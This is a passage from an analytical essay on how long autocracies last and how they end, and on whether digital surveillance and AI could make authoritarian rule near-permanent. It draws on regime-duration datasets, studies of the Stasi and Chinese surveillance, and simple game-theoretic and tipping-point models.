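Holling worried that managing fisheries and forests for a constant yield could make them more fragile. The catch of lake trout in Lake Michigan fluctuated around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, with no obvious sign of trouble. It then rose for four years and collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal was built. There were very few lampreys at the time, but decades of fishing had left the trout unable to withstand even a small extra loss. Holling thought that if the lamprey had not arrived, something else would have caused the collapse.

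Resilience researchers later used the term *rigidity trap* for a related condition in social systems. Strong controls that reinforce one another keep a system as it is, but also remove the variety and flexibility it would need to adapt. A dictatorship could fall into this trap by punishing everyone who reports bad news or tries a different policy. It would look extremely secure, then fail when something happened that its officials had never dealt with.

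This is a reason to doubt that tighter control always makes a system last longer. But it is called a trap because systems can stay in it for a long time, and the theory does not predict how long. The fragility also comes from a lack of information and experimentation, and a ruler might be able to get both from AI systems without tolerating dissent.

### Whether countries have basins of attraction

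Political scientists' yearly ratings of countries do cluster. *The Cultural Evolution of Democracy* (2011) examined 860 changes in countries' political institutions and found that most took place within autocracy or within democracy. Only 122 crossed from one to the other, 79 towards democracy and 43 away from it.

Two basins would produce two clusters, but so could a system without them. Klimm reproduces the persistence of full autocracies and full democracies with a simple model in which regimes at the extremes seldom change score, and any regime that does change is equally likely to land on any other score. On average, regimes in this model move towards the middle of the scale, whereas in a system with two basins they would tend to move away from it. A regime can therefore last because little disturbs it, even if nothing would restore it after a disturbance. This matters for recovery because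 persistence of this kind implies no hysteresis.

Uhlig and colleagues looked for basins more directly. They took yearly expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) for 1900 to 2021 and reduced them to two dimensions. One runs from autocracy to democracy, and the other captures a trade-off between civil liberties and the capacity to hold elections. They mapped stability by measuring how long countries starting at each point in this space took to move more than a short distance away.

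The few stable areas changed over time. From 1900 to 1930, one lay among the democracies and another lay between democracy and autocracy, occupied by colonies such as South Africa and monarchies such as Hungary and Japan. The middle one had disappeared by mid-century. A new one formed at the autocratic extreme, was strongest between 1960 and 1990, and has weakened since. Only the democratic area lasted throughout. On this evidence, a regime's security depends on its period as well as its institutions, and the stable area it occupies can disappear even if the regime itself has not changed.

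Uhlig and colleagues also measured sojourn times, the periods during which a country stays in roughly the same configuration. The distribution has a heavy tail of very long stays. In their fitted formula, the chance that a stay lasts longer than *t* years is about 1/*t*, which implies that about one stay in ten lasts more than a decade, one in a hundred more than a century, and one in a thousand more than a millennium. The mean of such a distribution is infinite, so the observed average keeps rising as the period of observation gets longer. If every stay is capped at 100 years, the average is 5.6 years, and with a cap of 1,000 years it is 7.9.

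An infinite mean duration does not imply permanence, because every stay can still end. Under this formula, a configuration that has lasted 50 years has about a 2% chance of ending in the next year and an even chance of lasting another 50. The yearly chance of ending falls roughly as 1/*t*, which is too slow to give any chance of lasting forever.

The formula cannot rule out permanence either, because the data cover only 122 years. If one stay in a hundred were permanent, the record would look much the same. The stability map is even less suited to the question, because Uhlig and colleagues left out every stay that was still ongoing when the data ended. A stay can also end with the same people in charge, for instance when a dictatorship reforms its electoral law.

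Uhlig and colleagues reproduced the movements of 108 countries between 1990 and 2020 with a random walk, in which each simulated country waits a random time and then makes a random jump. The waits and jumps follow the same distributions everywhere in the space, so the model contains no basins. Its good fit is evidence for long pauses and sudden moves, but not for hysteresis.

*Scaling laws of political regime dynamics* (Pirker-Diaz, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion*, compares how different kinds of regime move. It treats countries like particles in a fluid and measures how the average squared distance they travel grows with time. If this average grows in proportion to time, the motion is an ordinary random walk. Slower growth suggests that something is holding the countries back.

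Full democracies such as Norway moved slowly and in small steps. Electoral autocracies, which here include one-party states with uncontested elections, stayed still for long periods, then changed fast and far. Albania, for example, barely moved for most of the Cold War and then allowed multiparty elections in 1991. Between these autocracies and the mixed regimes lay a narrow, very unstable zone. The pattern fits a rigid system that resists change and then gives way suddenly. But Pirker-Diaz and colleagues fitted their curves to movements over one to three years and, like Klimm, treated countries as independent, so their results provide little evidence about what happens over centuries or in a world made up entirely of autocracies.

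Together, the two studies provide good evidence that some regimes remain stable for a very long time and then end abruptly. Decades of calm under an autocracy are therefore weak evidence of whether it will last or soon fall.

### When rulers can change the landscape

A deeper objection to borrowing from ecology is that rulers, unlike the bream that keep a lake murky, know a good deal about what keeps them in power and work to strengthen it. Schröder and colleagues define a system's environment as the factors that influence it without being influenced in return. Hardly any factor in politics fits that definition. For example, a government that benefits from weak courts can weaken them further, and its opponents can foresee this and try to stop it.

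The model can accommodate part of the objection. Suppose that the distribution of power itself affects conditions, so that *r* equals an outside component *r*₀ plus *x*. The equation becomes dx/dt = *r*₀ + 2*x* − *x*³, and the tipping points move from ±0.385 to about ±1.09. Outside conditions must then shift nearly three times as far to undo concentrated power. But people who share power can also use it to protect courts, elections and a free press, so the shift needed to concentrate power in the first place grows by the same factor.

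A ratchet, in which *r* rises for as long as power is concentrated and never falls, would be more dangerous. At first a revolt of size 1.00 would succeed, but it would take 1.30 when *r* reached 0.2 and 1.46 at 0.3. Once *r* passed 0.385, no revolt would have a lasting effect. Recovery would be possible only for a limited period, which would end without any dramatic sign because *x* would hardly have changed.

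Whether AI could work as a ratchet depends on who can still influence *r*. People are unlikely to forget how to build advanced AI, so the technical part of the change may be irreversible. But the advantage AI gives rulers also depends on who owns the systems, whose orders they follow and what everyone else can do with them. Laws, rivals and defectors could change these conditions, as long as some of them remain outside the ruler's control.

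## How long autocracies have lasted and what ended them

Most autocratic regimes since the Second World War have fallen within two decades, despite their rulers' efforts to shape conditions in their own favour. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some point between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people, and records when and how each ended.

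### Rulers, regimes and spells of autocracy

Geddes and colleagues define a regime by its rules, including unwritten ones about which group its leaders come from. When extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, a member of his inner circle took over and the regime continued. Military men governed Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, but the dataset lists three regimes for those years. Power passed from an alliance of populist officers and civilians to a junta of commanders, and then to a former colonel ruling in his own right.

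A regime ends when an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, when the government is removed by force and its successor follows different rules, or when the ruling group changes who can lead.

Autocratic regimes have typically outlasted their rulers, and autocracy has typically outlasted individual regimes. Dictators lasted about seven years on average before they were ousted, while the median regime lasted 14 years. The median unbroken spell of autocracy lasted 23 or 28 years, depending on which democracy ratings one uses. Only about 45% of leadership changes brought down the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy.

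According to *all_gwf_periods*, a published extract from the data, 223 of the 280 regimes had ended by the end of 2010 and 57 were still in power. The regimes had ruled for a combined 4,587 years, so they ended at an average rate of 4.9% a year. Somewhat fewer than half of the endings led to democracy, so autocracies democratised at a little over 2% a year, about the same rate as Przeworski and Limongi found with different data.

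### Which kinds lasted

Geddes and colleagues classify most regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. In a military regime, a group of officers who can restrain their leader has this control. A ruling party has it in a dominant-party regime, and a royal family has it in a monarchy. In a personalist regime, one person has it, and neither a party nor the officer corps can restrain that person.

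Military and personalist regimes had a median life of eight years. Dominant-party regimes and monarchies lasted much longer, often for as long as the country stayed autocratic. Monarchies failed at a rate of about 2% a year and military regimes at about 13%. If those rates stayed constant, monarchies would last 50 years on average and military regimes less than eight. Even the monarchies' failure rate is four times the 0.5% a year at which a regime would almost never end.

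Military and personalist regimes are similarly short-lived but end differently. Military rulers often negotiate their exit from power, and military regimes are the only type that gave way to democracy more often than to a new autocracy. Personalist rulers have more to fear from leaving, since 69% of them faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. Force ended more than 80% of the personalist regimes that fell.

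Across all types of autocracy, fewer than one in five forced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of unforced ones. Geddes and colleagues acknowledge that these are simple comparisons. Force may make democracy less likely, or democracy may already be less likely in countries where rulers stay until someone removes them.

A ruler who governed through AI systems, without a strong party or officer corps, would resemble a personalist dictator. Past personalist dictatorships were fragile because they needed soldiers and officials but had few institutions to keep them loyal. A ruler with AI may not share that weakness. If such a ruler fell, though, democracy might be unlikely to follow, as it was after past personalist dictatorships.

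### The exit routes

The coding scheme set out in *gwf_all* has nine categories of ending. Coups were the most common, followed by elections.

| How the regime ended | Regimes | Share of endings |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | 77 | 35% |
| Election | 59 | 26% |
| Popular uprising | 38 | 17% |
| Insurgency or civil war | 17 | 8% |
| Other | 32 | 14% |

The incumbent lost 28 of the elections, and in the other 31 no incumbent stood and an opponent won. The last row combines four categories: insiders changed the regime's rules, a new autocratic leader took over and changed them, a foreign power invaded or imposed a government, or the state collapsed or ceased to exist. More than half of all the endings involved no deaths, but 28 involved more than a thousand each.

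A ruler's death has no category of its own. It ends a regime only through what other people do next, so it is better seen as an occasion for a coup, an uprising or a change of rules. Elections ended more than a quarter of the regimes that fell, though Orwell's and 80,000 Hours' lists of ways regimes end omit them.

The way autocracies end has also changed. In *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright count 198 autocracies that fell between 1946 and 2000, about a third of them to coups and 16% to protests. Of the 44 that fell between 2000 and 2017, about 9% fell to coups, 23% to protests and 43% through elections. They conclude that protest has become the most significant threat to autocrats.

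In absolute numbers, though, protests brought down a little more than one autocracy every two years in both periods. Endings by coup changed more, falling from more than one a year to about one every four years. Endings of all kinds fell from 3.6 a year to 2.4, which fits Kendall-Taylor and colleagues' estimate that the typical dictatorship's lifetime has more than doubled since 2000.

These counts don't measure the risk that a given autocracy would end, because the number of autocracies also changed. The routes also overlap, because many of the elections followed mass protests. Even so, the figures suggest that one route can become very rare without the others making up the difference.

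### Regimes born in violent revolution

The most durable autocracies of the past century, apart from a few Gulf monarchies, began in violent revolutions. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, used the same dataset to list 355 autocracies since 1900 and classed 20 as revolutionary. They counted an autocracy as revolutionary if a movement from outside the state had violently overthrown the old regime, the old state had collapsed, and the new rulers had tried to remake society by force. This definition excludes military coups, the Nazis' rise to power and the mostly peaceful uprisings of 1989.

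Of the revolutionary regimes, 71% lasted 30 years or more, compared with 19% of the others. If the risk of collapse were constant, those figures would imply yearly risks of about 1.1% and 5.4%. The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) gives average lifetimes of nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and 15 years for the others, though such averages understate how long regimes still in power will last. The gap remains when Levitsky and Way control for economic development, growth, oil wealth and type of regime. Even compared only with other party-based regimes, revolutionary ones were less than half as likely to collapse in a given year.

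Levitsky and Way's explanation begins with the recklessness of revolutionary governments. Most are weak at first, but they seize property, attack religious or ethnic hierarchies and try to export their revolution. These policies create powerful enemies, and 17 of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. Some regimes fell in those wars, including the Hungarian Soviet Republic in 1919 and the Khmer Rouge in 1979, but those that survived usually emerged much stronger.

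One reason is that the ruling elite stays united. When any split might let the enemy win, defection looks like treason. Leon Trotsky, a hero of the Russian civil war who despised Stalin, pledged loyalty to Stalin's ruling group even after it had excluded him.

The security forces also become unusually loyal. The old army is gone, so the revolutionaries build a new one, put their comrades in command and place party cells inside it. Only two of the 20 regimes, in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, fell to coups. Officers who fought for the revolution are more willing to use force against protesters, as in Beijing in 1989.

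Finally, war gives the new rulers an excuse and the means to destroy their rivals. The Bolsheviks eliminated the other socialist parties during the civil war, and the Vietnamese communists wiped out competing nationalist and religious organisations while fighting the French. Protests may still break out later, but they are hard to sustain without the support of independent churches, unions or parties.

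Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau provide a partial test of the theory. Their revolutionaries moderated their programmes early and provoked less resistance. As the theory predicts, their elites were more divided and their armies less reliable. Bolivia's regime lasted 12 years, but Algeria's survived a series of crises.

The link between revolutionary origins and long life is strong for such a small group, but the evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Levitsky and Way class an elite as cohesive if senior figures rarely defect, even in crises, and an army as loyal if it almost never attempts a coup. Both criteria come close to measuring survival itself. Eleven of the 20 regimes had ended by the time Levitsky and Way wrote. Military defeat destroyed four early, and coups ended two. Of the remaining five, Mexico's lasted until 2000 and the other four fell in 1990 or 1991. These near-simultaneous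 collapses suggest that even very durable regimes can share a weakness, so their risks of collapse are not independent.

Levitsky and Way also argue that this protection weakens as threats recede and the founding generation dies, and that elite cohesion tends to be lost first. If so, a revolutionary regime's risk of falling may be low for decades and then rise.

### The Soviet Union and North Korea

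The Soviet regime lasted 74 years, counting from the Bolshevik seizure of power in 1917. Its gravest test came in June 1941, when Germany invaded and overran much of the west of the country. Stalin had ignored repeated intelligence warnings and had purged 90% of the top military officials a few years earlier. Days after the invasion began, he withdrew to his country house. By one account, when members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, came to see him, he seemed to expect them to arrest him. They left him in power, and neither the army nor the population rose against him.

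Half a century later, the Soviet regime, which had survived famine, terror and world war, collapsed within a few years with no invader in the country. Mikhail Gorbachev, the party's leader, had begun reforms to fix the regime's economic and political weaknesses. George Anderson, in a review of Levitsky and Way's book, describes the reforms' unintended effect as "knocking the props out from under the party". Elections in 1990 and peaceful protests after a failed coup in 1991 completed the collapse.

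North Korea's regime has ruled since 1948, longer than the Soviet regime lasted. It is not among Levitsky and Way's 20 revolutionary regimes, and its founders came to power under Soviet occupation. But it fought a devastating war within two years and has faced a hostile superpower ever since, and these threats could have produced the same kind of siege mentality found in revolutionary regimes. Power has passed twice from father to son. The state also watches its people exceptionally closely. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues cite one security agent or informant for every 40 citizens, compared with one for every 5,090 in Saddam Hussein's Iraq. No North Korean leader has attempted political reforms like Gorbachev's.

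North Korea's 78 years do not show that sufficiently thorough control can last indefinitely if no leader loosens it, because chance alone would produce some long survivors. If 280 regimes each had a constant 4.9% chance of ending each year, about six would last 78 years. By the rule of three, 78 years without an exit is also compatible with an annual risk of up to about 3.8%. North Korea's true risk may be far lower, but its long survival does not establish this.

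### How often declining democracies recover

A country might also turn back towards democracy before autocracy takes hold. Marina Nord and colleagues use V-Dem's democracy ratings to study cases in which autocratisation is "closely followed by and inherently linked to" a substantial rise in democracy. They call these democratic turnarounds. A turnaround can restore the earlier level of democracy, exceed it or fall short of it.

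Croissant and Lott (2024), in *Democratic Resilience in the Twenty-First Century*, applied this definition to 77 episodes of autocratisation that were under way at some point after 2000. They found 33 turnarounds, of which 19 restored the earlier level of democracy, 10 exceeded it and 4 fell short. The turnarounds made up 43% of all the episodes, or 56% of those that had finished by 2023.

Seventeen of these 33 recoveries did not last, and the country had entered a new episode of autocratisation by 2023. Burkina Faso, for example, completed a turnaround in 2016, began to decline again in 2018 and then lost its democracy. All the countries in the sample had also recently been democracies by at least one measure. Many still had opposition parties and some independent courts to rebuild from, which people under an entrenched autocracy would lack.

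Researchers also disagree about how to measure democracy. Critics such as Little and Meng argue that expert ratings may reflect the raters' biases. Croissant and Lott reply that supposedly objective indicators miss much of what makes a country democratic and also depend on the observer's judgment. But they concede that turnarounds may be a flawed measure of recovery. Tunisia, for instance, counts as a partial turnaround between 2013 and 2023, although its president suspended parliament in 2021.

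Croissant and Lott then studied what makes democracies resilient by combining nine indicators, including past experience of democracy, the rule of law, political polarisation, civil society and public trust, into an index of resilience capacity from 0 to 1. In their model, a democracy scoring 0.2 has a 5% chance of starting to become more autocratic in a given year, while one scoring 0.6 has a 0.2% chance. For democracies already in decline, raising the score from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the yearly chance of breakdown from 6.2% to 0.02%.

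The same capacities did not predict recovery. In the year before the decline began, the average score was 0.308 in democracies that later broke down and 0.305 in countries that later regained their old level of democracy. Countries that ended up more democratic than before had averaged only 0.218.

This might be a political form of hysteresis, but Croissant and Lott had too few cases for a proper statistical test. There is also a selection problem. A country with strong institutions may start to decline only when unusually powerful forces are pushing it, and those same forces then make recovery harder. Strong institutions could therefore help countries recover even if the averages show no effect.

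*Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) pairs five democracies that survived an elected leader's attempt to dismantle them with similar democracies that did not. Leaders in both groups often attacked the media, civil society and the courts. The leaders who failed had made serious errors, such as a major policy blunder, and lost office as a result. Those who succeeded had mostly avoided such errors or limited the damage, often by appealing to ethnic loyalties.

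This evidence is only suggestive, because in hindsight it is easy to find errors in the career of any leader who lost. But if Williamson and colleagues are right, these democracies recovered partly because their leaders misjudged what they could get away with. Better advice, from people or AI systems, could make such misjudgments less common.

### What the exits depended on

Nearly every exit in these records depended either on people the ruler needed or on force from outside. A coup requires officers, and changing a regime's rules from within requires insiders. An autocrat loses an election only if officials count the votes and the security forces let the winner take office. Uprisings often succeed because soldiers or police refuse to keep shooting. Levitsky and Way give Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003, and Egypt and Tunisia in 2011 as examples of governments that fell because they were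 unwilling or unable to sustain repression. Insurgents and invaders can win even if the ruler's forces stay loyal, but they need territory, money or weapons that the ruler does not control.

All of these records predate AI systems that could do much of those people's work. Geddes and colleagues' data end in 2010, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues' counts in 2017, and Croissant and Lott's episodes in 2023. They provide a baseline for judging what AI would have to change. To make an average autocracy near-absorbing, AI would have to cut its yearly hazard by about nine-tenths, but for a revolutionary regime with a hazard of 1.1%, a cut of a little more than half would be enough. AI might therefore bring a regime close to permanence most easily where the elite is already united, the army is loyal and the opposition has been destroyed. It would be even more dangerous if it could create those conditions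 without the wars that produced them in the past.

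## What digital surveillance has done for autocracies, and where it fails

A secret police force can break up an opposition without a war. East Germany's Stasi watched its population more closely than almost any other force before the internet, so its record is a natural baseline for judging what digital surveillance adds.

### The Stasi

The East German government founded the Stasi in 1950 and soon had reason to expand it. Strikes and demonstrations spread across the country in June 1953, and about 2.7 million people, a fifth of the population, left between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. By 1989, the Stasi had almost 100,000 regular employees in a country of about 16 million, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Digital Dictators* (2020). It also had informers, ordinary people who secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government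 Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) puts them at around 1% of the population. On that estimate, staff and informers together made up about one person in 62, close to the one spy for every 66 citizens cited in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020). Other accounts put the number of informers far higher, between 500,000 and two million.

Lichter and colleagues measured how Stasi spying affected people after the regime had gone. Stasi district offices ran their own territories, and some recruited many more informers than others, while the central government decided almost everything else. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border therefore differed in how heavily they were spied on, but in little else. Where informer density was one standard deviation higher than in the neighbouring county, a gap of over a third of the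 average density, people trusted strangers less and took less interest in politics after German reunification. They also earned 84 euros a month less and spent more time unemployed.

The effect on trust was only a tenth of a standard deviation, but it persisted after the state that caused it was gone. Croissant and Lott count public trust among the things that protect a democracy from decline, so a surveillance state may leave its democratic successor a little easier to undermine.

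Evidence is mixed on whether secret police prevent protest. *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024) covered 111 non-democratic countries between 1962 and 2010 and found less protest when a country had a secret police force. The difference was larger than the drop in protest in South Africa after its first multiparty elections in 1994. The study did not test whether regimes with secret police lasted longer. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski, 2022) found that communities in communist Poland that were exposed to secret police officers were more likely to organise protests, though they committed less sabotage. Hager and Krakowski corrected three errors in the article in 2024. Choulis and colleagues also cite evidence that political imprisonment provoked protests in East Germany. A secret police force may well frighten people in most of a country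 but anger those who live where its officers are most active.

East Germany was fairly calm through the 1960s and most of the 1970s. Dissent then revived, the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and the state ceased to exist less than a year later. The Stasi could identify dissidents, but once large crowds were on the streets, the government's survival depended on whether anyone would use force against them. Soviet troops, who had crushed the uprising of 1953, stayed in their barracks in 1989.

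### Digital repression across countries

Most dictatorships could never afford a surveillance force like East Germany's Stasi. Frantz and colleagues, who also counted how autocracies have fallen since 1946, argue that digital tools remove this limit, because a government can buy the technology and train a small group of officials to use it. They also report that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and almost 25 years since then.

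The timing alone is weak evidence that technology made regimes last longer. The number of regimes ending each year fell mostly because coups became rarer, and filtering the internet does little to stop officers from plotting in a barracks. Regimes still in power in 2000 had also survived the end of the Cold War, when many weaker ones fell.

For a better test, Frantz and colleagues built an index of digital repression from country experts' ratings of six practices, including internet filtering, social media monitoring and internet shutdowns. They then compared each dictatorship with itself at times between 2001 and 2017 when it used more or less digital repression. They used the previous year's score so that a protest could not affect the score used to explain it.

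When a regime's score rose by one point, a little more than a standard deviation, the chance of any anti-government protest in a given year fell by four to six percentage points, from a baseline of 58%. The number of protests fell by 6% to 10%. Increases in digital repression also came with more torture and political killing. In Egypt, for example, the government hacked its critics' phones and used what it found to arrest at least 33 of them. Surveillance seems to help governments choose their victims more precisely, but these data show no sign that it makes them less violent.

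The results on survival are much weaker. Only 41 regimes collapsed in the period, a rate of about 3.7% a year. Regimes that scored one point higher had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant under other standard methods. When Frantz and colleagues compared each regime with itself over time, the effect was close to zero and not significant.

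Even on the favourable estimate, a regime would be far from permanent. Its yearly risk of ending would fall from 3.7% to 2.4%, and its average life would rise from 27 years to 42. To be near-absorbing, it would need a yearly risk of 0.5% or less.

Digital repression can reduce protest while barely affecting a regime's survival, because most protests never threaten the regime. Protests took place in more than 600 of the regime-years in the data but brought down only about ten regimes. If every protest were equally dangerous, cutting the share of years with protests from 58% to 53% would lower a regime's overall risk of collapse in a given year only from about 3.7% to 3.6%. A study with 41 collapses could not detect a change that small. The true effect could be smaller if repression mainly discourages protests that would have died out anyway, or much larger if it stops the few that would have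 grown, and protest counts can't show which is the case.

### Evidence from inside China

Regimes differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of surveillance by comparing countries. China allows a closer comparison, because its government completed surveillance systems in some places years before it did in others.

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from the problem that dictators cannot tell determined opponents from mildly dissatisfied citizens, because people who hate the regime have good reason to hide it. A ruler in this position may do best to spend money on welfare and public services, which keep the mildly dissatisfied from protesting. A ruler who can identify the determined opponents can arrest them instead, and has less need to please everyone else.

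Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing to petition the central government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had finished this phase by 2005, while some 280 had not. Using a difference-in-differences design, Xu compared how spending changed in counties that had a finished system and in those that did not. This removes the effect of fixed differences between the two groups, but it assumes that both would otherwise have followed the same trend.

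Public security spending rose by 4% to 12% more in counties with the system, depending on the method, and welfare spending grew more slowly. Xu also studied a later phase, in which about 660 pilot counties received networks of street cameras. The number of political prisoners there nearly doubled relative to other counties. The numbers were small, averaging 0.13 new prisoners per county per year, and came from human rights organisations' incomplete lists. But the result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where political arrests are most common.

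By 2017 the gap in prisoner numbers had closed. Xu could not determine whether the police had already arrested most active dissidents or dissidents had learned to hide. The regime had become safer if the police had arrested nearly everyone able to lead an uprising, but not if those leaders were still free and the police could no longer find them.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring the effect of AI itself. It matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of local police purchases. Police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. This makes simple comparisons between places misleading, because those with the most AI have often had the most unrest.

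Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather. Rain, thunder and wind affect whether people take part in unrest, but today's thunderstorm cannot have influenced what the police bought last year. Weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where police already had more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by about half. Cameras without AI had no such effect. Neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools, which suggests that the results do not simply reflect better-run or more modern local governments.

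The margin of error on the estimate for AI alone runs from almost no reduction to about a half. The estimate also concerns protests that depend on the weather, which are probably marginal, since a movement able to overthrow a government would be unlikely to stay at home because of thunder. All of the unrest took place under one regime that did not fall, so the study cannot estimate how likely a regime is to fall in a given period. Beraja and colleagues caution that China's political stability does not yet rest mainly on AI.

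Their findings on AI companies bear more directly on permanence. Two years after winning police contracts that followed local unrest, firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of almost half. Many of these products were for commercial customers, and the firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest thus led to purchases, purchases led to better AI, and AI reduced later unrest. This resembles the ratchet in the model of tipping points, in which holding power steadily improves the conditions for keeping it. However, the data don't show how far the process can go, and each further purchase may suppress less unrest than the last.

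### When technology helps both sides

Opponents of a government can use new technology too. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a game-theoretic model in which better technology makes repression easier for the government and organising easier for the opposition. The government chooses a level of preventive repression, *r*, and the opposition chooses how much effort, *p*, to put into organising. Repression prevents the opposition from mobilising with probability S(*r*). If it fails, the opposition brings down the government with probability G(*p*). The chance that the government falls is therefore (1 − S(*r*)) × G(*p*).

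In this model, better technology always increases repression, both because repression becomes easier and because the government expects a more active opposition. The opposition's effort can rise or fall, since organising also becomes easier but is more likely to be wasted. As technology improves, the government's chance of falling may therefore rise at some stages and drop at others.

In a simple version, let S(*r*) = *r* and G(*p*) = *p*, and let each side's cost be the square of its effort divided by 2*t*, where *t* is the level of technology. Each side increases its effort until the added cost equals the added benefit, which gives *r* = *tp* for the government and *p* = *t*(1 − *r*) for the opposition. The government's chance of falling is then *t*/(1 + *t*²)².

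| Technology, *t* | Repression, *r* | Opposition effort, *p* | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 1.4% |

Technology at first endangers this government and later protects it, even though it cuts both sides' costs equally. Something similar may have happened with social media, which helped protesters overthrow long-serving dictators in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen before other governments learned to use it against protesters. The numbers in the table are illustrative, however, and different assumptions would change the shape of the curve.

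If the two sides played this game every year, with *t* starting at 1 and rising by 1 each year, the yearly hazards would add up to about 0.4, and the government would have about a 64% chance of never falling. This is not a forecast, because the model leaves out palace coups, foreign armies and everything else that could remove a government. But it does mean that equal access to technology would not guarantee that uprisings remain a way to remove a government.

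A government and its opponents may not have equal access to technology. In Dragu and Lupu's model, a technology that helps only the government always lowers the chance of an overthrow, and they give facial recognition as a likely example. A government that can choose which technologies to permit also has a strong incentive to block those that help only its opponents.

### The calibration dilemma

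Dragu and Lupu assume that technology makes repression easier. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, question how far this holds for AI. They accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect, and at filtering content with predictable features. But they doubt that it can pick out future opponents from millions of people nobody suspects.

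A surveillance system for identifying opponents would give each person a risk score, and somebody would have to set the threshold at which the police act. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people and make new enemies, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

The dilemma is severe because real threats are rare. Suppose a city of a million people has ten real threats, and a test flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about ten real threats and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the people flagged is a threat.

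Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI cannot solve the problem, and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". They may be right about perfection, but the arithmetic of rare events does not rule out enormous improvements. The police could run a second test on everyone the first one flagged. If that test is also 99% accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will clear all but about 100 of the innocent people. A third such test would leave about one.

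The table shows these results and two less favourable cases. In one, every test wrongly flags the same 1,000 innocent people. In the other, real opponents are careful enough that each test catches only half of them.

| Number of tests | Innocent people flagged, independent errors | Innocent people flagged, 1,000 shared errors | Real threats flagged, no evasion | Real threats flagged, with evasion |
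|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,090 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 | 9.7 | 1.3 |

Tests that draw on the same data are likely to share errors. A courier who visits dozens of strangers a day may look like an organiser to any program that analyses phone locations, so running three such programs does not help. A useful second test needs a different kind of evidence, such as the content of the courier's messages. Police officers could never read the messages of 10,000 people in every city, which is why Anastasopoulos and Lian expect human checks to become a bottleneck. AI agents could plausibly do much of that reading, so better AI would ease that bottleneck.

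Adding tests is less effective against evasion. If opponents leave their phones at home and speak in code, police who run three tests in a row find only one or two of the ten. Requiring several tests to agree causes the police to miss more opponents, because an opponent has to fool only one test to escape detection.

Some forms of evasion do stop working. Internet users in China once got past automatic filters by replacing "harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship, with "river crab", which sounds the same in Chinese, and by turning images of text upside down. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* (2026), newer models can interpret such wordplay from its context and read the inverted text. Detection systems go out of date as people adapt to them, as Anastasopoulos and Lian argue, but the police can keep updating them, and citizens may not stay ahead.

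Falsified data may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. Local officials hide unrest or exaggerate threats, depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. Companies oversell their systems. Ordinary people profess loyalty they do not feel, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. The more they fear surveillance, the more they do this, so a system trained on their behaviour may misclassify obedience as support.

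The police also cannot reliably check the results. Someone who quietly opposes the regime but has never acted against it leaves no record of being an opponent. The system's builders would therefore struggle to tell whether it was 99% accurate or much worse, and past arrests would be a poor guide if the police had often arrested the wrong people.

But false alarms need not harm a government as much as Anastasopoulos and Lian suppose. The Stasi had one agent per 66 people, or about 15,000 per million, enough to assign one to each of the 10,000 people flagged in the example. A modern state could monitor all of them by computer. If it did so secretly, most would never know and would have no new grievance. The dilemma is much worse for a government that arrests people or stops them from travelling because of a score.

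Some current failures have more to do with a lack of money and competence than with the limits of prediction. According to The Insider, Russia had connected only about 7% of its 15 million video cameras to AI by May 2026. Its security service, the FSB, also commissioned a system to forecast protests from news reports, but the contractor never managed to finish it.

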